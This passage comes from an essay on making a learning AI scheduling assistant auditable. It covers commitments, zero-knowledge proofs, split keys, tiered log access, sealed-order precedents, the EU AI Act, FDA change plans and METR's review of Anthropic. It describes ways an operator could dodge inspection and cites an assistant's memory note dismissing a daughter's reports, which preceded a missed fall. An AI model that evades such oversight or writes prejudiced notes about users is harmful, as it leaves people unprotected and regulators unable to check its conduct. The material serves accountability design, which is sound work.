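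For some rules, the company could avoid daily verdicts by proving in advance that a violation is impossible. For example, it could add a few lines of code that replace any urgency score above 80 with 80 before the rest of the assistant uses it. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) present a way to prove that a secret system always obeys a public rule. They tested a prototype on small systems written as either graphs of states or sets of simple numerical commands. A language model doesn't fit either form, but the code that caps the score does. The proof would cover every possible message, so it would reveal nothing about what any family had written. The overseer would then only need evidence that the assistant was running that code.

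## Who may open the sealed part of the record?

In September the daughter complains that nobody came when her father fell. The cause is the note from March, "daughter tends to exaggerate". The log holds only a commitment to that note, so someone has to open the commitment. If the company decides at that point who may do so, it sets the terms of an investigation into itself. The company and its regulator should therefore agree on the rules for opening the record when they write the update policy.

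### What each reader needs

A log is only evidence. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that accountability also needs a forum that can question the operator and require a correction. The people involved need different things from the record, so Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for separate readers, all tied to the same underlying record. For the scheduling assistant, the views might be:

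| Reader | Routine access | Further access, and what unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Families | Their bookings, the memory entries about them, and a way to correct both | The reasons for a particular decision, after a complaint |
| Nurses and other affected people | Any action that involved them, the company responsible, and a way to challenge it | The same reasons, without the family's details |
| The company's staff | Verdicts, faults, and the state they need for maintenance | Families' messages, while repairing a specific fault |
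| Outside auditor | Plain fields, proofs, policy versions and approvals | The sealed values behind a failed or missing proof |
| Regulator | The auditor's findings, and totals for the whole sector | Everything relevant to an incident, by agreement or court order |

Under the first row, the daughter could have read what the assistant remembered about her and objected in March, which might have prevented the complaint.

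Published designs rarely address the needs of affected people. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37, ways to recover from a wrong action in two, and a way to challenge a wrong action in one. They picked documents that describe the software around the agent in detail, so the sample isn't representative, and operators may have controls that they don't publish.

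### What should unlock more

The event that unlocks the record should also determine how much of it opens. If the size proof for Tuesday's update fails, the auditor needs Monday's and Tuesday's adapters but no one's messages. After a missed fall, an investigator doesn't need the adapters at first. She needs that family's entries and any memory that influenced the decision, which she can find through the links between entries. A missing proof must count as a failed one, or the company could avoid an inspection by withholding the proof.

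A court order is useful when the regulator and the company disagree about scope, because neither should settle that alone. For example, the regulator may want every family's messages from the summer, and the company may offer one family's. Chan and colleagues warn that whoever collects information about agents could sell it or abuse it for surveillance. They suggest recording less detail when that is enough, such as the fact that an agent used a tool without the inputs and outputs.

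An auditor who needs more than a verdict can also ask for another proof about the sealed values without opening the file. These requests should stay within limits agreed beforehand, so that she can't extract a value one question at a time. If the company refuses a request, it can go to a judge or regulator. The log should record every opening, including who opened which commitments and why.

### A key in three parts

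An auditor who holds the only key can open any entry without waiting for an incident, and so can anyone who breaks into the auditor's systems. METR's *Updates* report two security incidents at the evaluator in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public AI models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The recorder can instead encrypt the sealed values and split the key. Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The recorder picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line 5 + 3x, with all arithmetic modulo 11. The company gets the line's value at x = 1, which is 8. The regulator gets the value at x = 2, which is 0, and a patients' ombudsman gets the value at x = 3, which is 3. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. One holder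 alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line through that holder's point. Real keys are much longer numbers, but the method is the same.

Requiring more holders to open the sealed part makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose each of three holders independently has a 5% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of having it stolen. If all three shares are necessary, the chance of losing the key is about 14%, and the chance that a thief gets it is about 0.01%. If any two are enough, both chances are about 0.7%. Requiring all three also gives the company a veto, since it can claim to have lost its share, so two out of three is clearly better for an investigation into the company.

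Splitting the key hides nothing from the company, which normally still has the original memory file. The benefit is that investigators can read an encrypted copy, stored elsewhere, even if the company has destroyed the original. A few details determine whether this works:

- Each entry needs its own key. Otherwise, opening the note from March opens the whole year.
- The company might encrypt something other than what it committed to. Investigators would notice when they opened it, because the contents wouldn't match the commitment, but by then the evidence might be gone. A zero-knowledge proof can show beforehand that the two match.
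- When a family has its data deleted, the encrypted copy has to become unreadable too, so enough holders must destroy their shares.

Because the key is split, neither the regulator nor the ombudsman can open the sealed part of the record alone, but they could still combine their shares without a good reason and tell nobody.

### Sealed court orders

American courts have faced much the same problem with electronic surveillance. A judge can order a technology company to hand over a user's data, seal the order so the suspect doesn't learn of it, and forbid the company to mention it. In 2016, US law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data on 57,392 accounts.

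Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who ruled on such requests, complained that courts forget sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. The targets can't appeal against orders they don't know about, and neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance takes place. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order with a few general facts about it. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, extend his idea with cryptography:

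1. The judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data that it handed over, and a proof that it handed over only what the order covered.
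4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the order and check it against the commitment.

Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under their system, his requests would not have matched any genuine order. If linking a request to a specific order would itself reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of last month's orders without identifying which.

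The courts can also publish totals without pooling their files. Each judge splits her figure into twelve random shares and sends one to each of the twelve regional appeal courts, which compute the total together. The individual figures stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts is honest. In a simulation with made-up data, the twelve courts added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds, while 300 judges computing directly among themselves took nearly eight minutes. The courts can count how many judges issued more than ten orders for data from Google, though this is much slower. A health regulator could use the same method to count how many care assistants failed a size check this year without learning which companies run them.

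In surveillance, both the records and the rules may be secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs so that the public can verify that secret records obey secret rules. The design also prevents back-dating and makes deletions accountable. In one variant, an organisation pays a fee that depends on a record's contents, such as evidence of a violation, while those contents stay private. A company that considers its update policy a trade secret could use such a scheme and show the policy only to a regulator.

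### Where agents differ from courts

Frankle and colleagues trust judges to post honest commitments, and assume only that they may be forgetful or curious. That is reasonable, since a judge has no stake in the agency's investigation. But the head of care who approves the assistant's new adapter works for the company that trained it. Copying the courts' arrangement would require someone outside the company to approve updates, or at least to approve the policy and the program that checks the updates.

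In the surveillance system, the agency and the company can also watch each other. If the agency posts one request and sends another, the company sees the difference and can report it. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger won't reveal a violation if the two collude. They rely on the trial judge to check that the proper entries exist before admitting the data as evidence. Updates to an agent usually involve only the operator and rarely reach a courtroom. The nearest equivalent is a server, outside the operator's control, that won't load an adapter without a log entry.

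A court order can usually be unsealed once the investigation is over, because disclosing it is then harmless. No single date works for the assistant's whole record, because its parts stay sensitive for different lengths of time. An old adapter loses its commercial value, so the company could agree to open it after a few years. A family's medical history may stay sensitive for life and should have no scheduled release date.

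People can read an unsealed court order and judge whether it was justified, but an unsealed adapter is several million numbers. To learn what it does, an investigator has to run it, so she also needs the frozen model, the harness and the settings from the day in question.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk. A program that only books visits would probably not qualify. But the Act's high-risk list includes systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for sending medical help, which is close to what the assistant's urgency score does.

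Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify a *substantial modification*. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation that uses the system, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a learning agent. The assistant wrote its note in March, so the company might lawfully have deleted the log by late September. These articles also don't require a log that outsiders can check for tampering.

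The Act has a form of tiered access. Under Article 21, authorities can obtain the logs by giving reasons. Under Article 74, they can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

As passed, the Act applied its high-risk duties to most listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that set later deadlines of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The binding dates are those in the amended Act, which may differ from the proposal's.

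Article 43 deals with learning directly. If a provider specifies in advance how a system may change, and the initial assessment covers those changes, they don't count as a substantial modification. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more detailed version of this idea. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application, in three parts:

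- a description of the changes it intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, tests of performance and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The FDA's guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, so a plan could in principle cover nightly retraining.

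Such a plan is an update policy already in use, and it shows that a regulator can approve a set of changes before they are made. Its limits mostly concern how well the device performs, which matters more to patients than technical details such as the rank of a matrix. But the evidence that a manufacturer followed the plan is the manufacturer's own documentation, which the FDA can inspect. Commitments and proofs could strengthen that evidence without changing the legal arrangement.

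Technical standards are at an earlier stage. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Such drafts are works in progress with no official force, and the May version was set to expire on 19 November 2026. In the proposed design, users, agents and outside services each record their own part of an interaction, and shared identifiers link the records. A service's record describes the request that actually arrived, even if the agent reported something different.

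The draft proposes four types of record: interactions with people, actions, delegations of authority, and changes in permission. An auditor could use the last type to reconstruct what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. None of the four covers changes to the agent's weights or memory. Attestations attached to the records could show which configuration was running, so an auditor might notice that the configuration had changed from one day to the next, but she would need a lineage log to find out whether the change was allowed.

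### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A case from November 2026 shows how one outside reader can see the sealed part and share its conclusions with the public. The nonprofit METR investigated how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

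METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, lists the terms of access. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended materially on what was removed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

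Readers still got the main benchmark estimate, which was that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny notes that other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4, so readers could see how much the estimate depended on METR's choices. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that readers also learned the codenames of unreleased models and when their training ended. A table listed which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

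They could not run the benchmarks on the unreleased models or examine the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among the redactions. That analysis is relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Losing access to such evidence is more serious than missing figures in a calculation, because two careful readers might have interpreted it differently.

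ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on the company's reasons for the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Readers can't judge that argument without seeing what Anthropic removed. For an earlier, different Anthropic report, they had METR's (2025) review, which drew on the full text and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. McCandlish's argument against publication is also much weaker as an argument against letting a second evaluator or a regulator read the same evidence in confidence, which could provide the second opinion the public lacked.

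If Anthropic had published cryptographic commitments to the data when METR read it, a later reader with access could confirm that the data hadn't changed. Anthropic could also have proved in zero knowledge that the figure of 1.9 followed from the committed scores. But neither would have shown that METR weighed the interviews sensibly.

Anthropic's risk report from August shows how a proof about a threshold could mislead. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,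 research group says* reports that METR found the public version understated the acceleration overall. A zero-knowledge proof that the central estimate was below two would have been valid but would still have misled readers. METR could correct the impression because it had read both versions.
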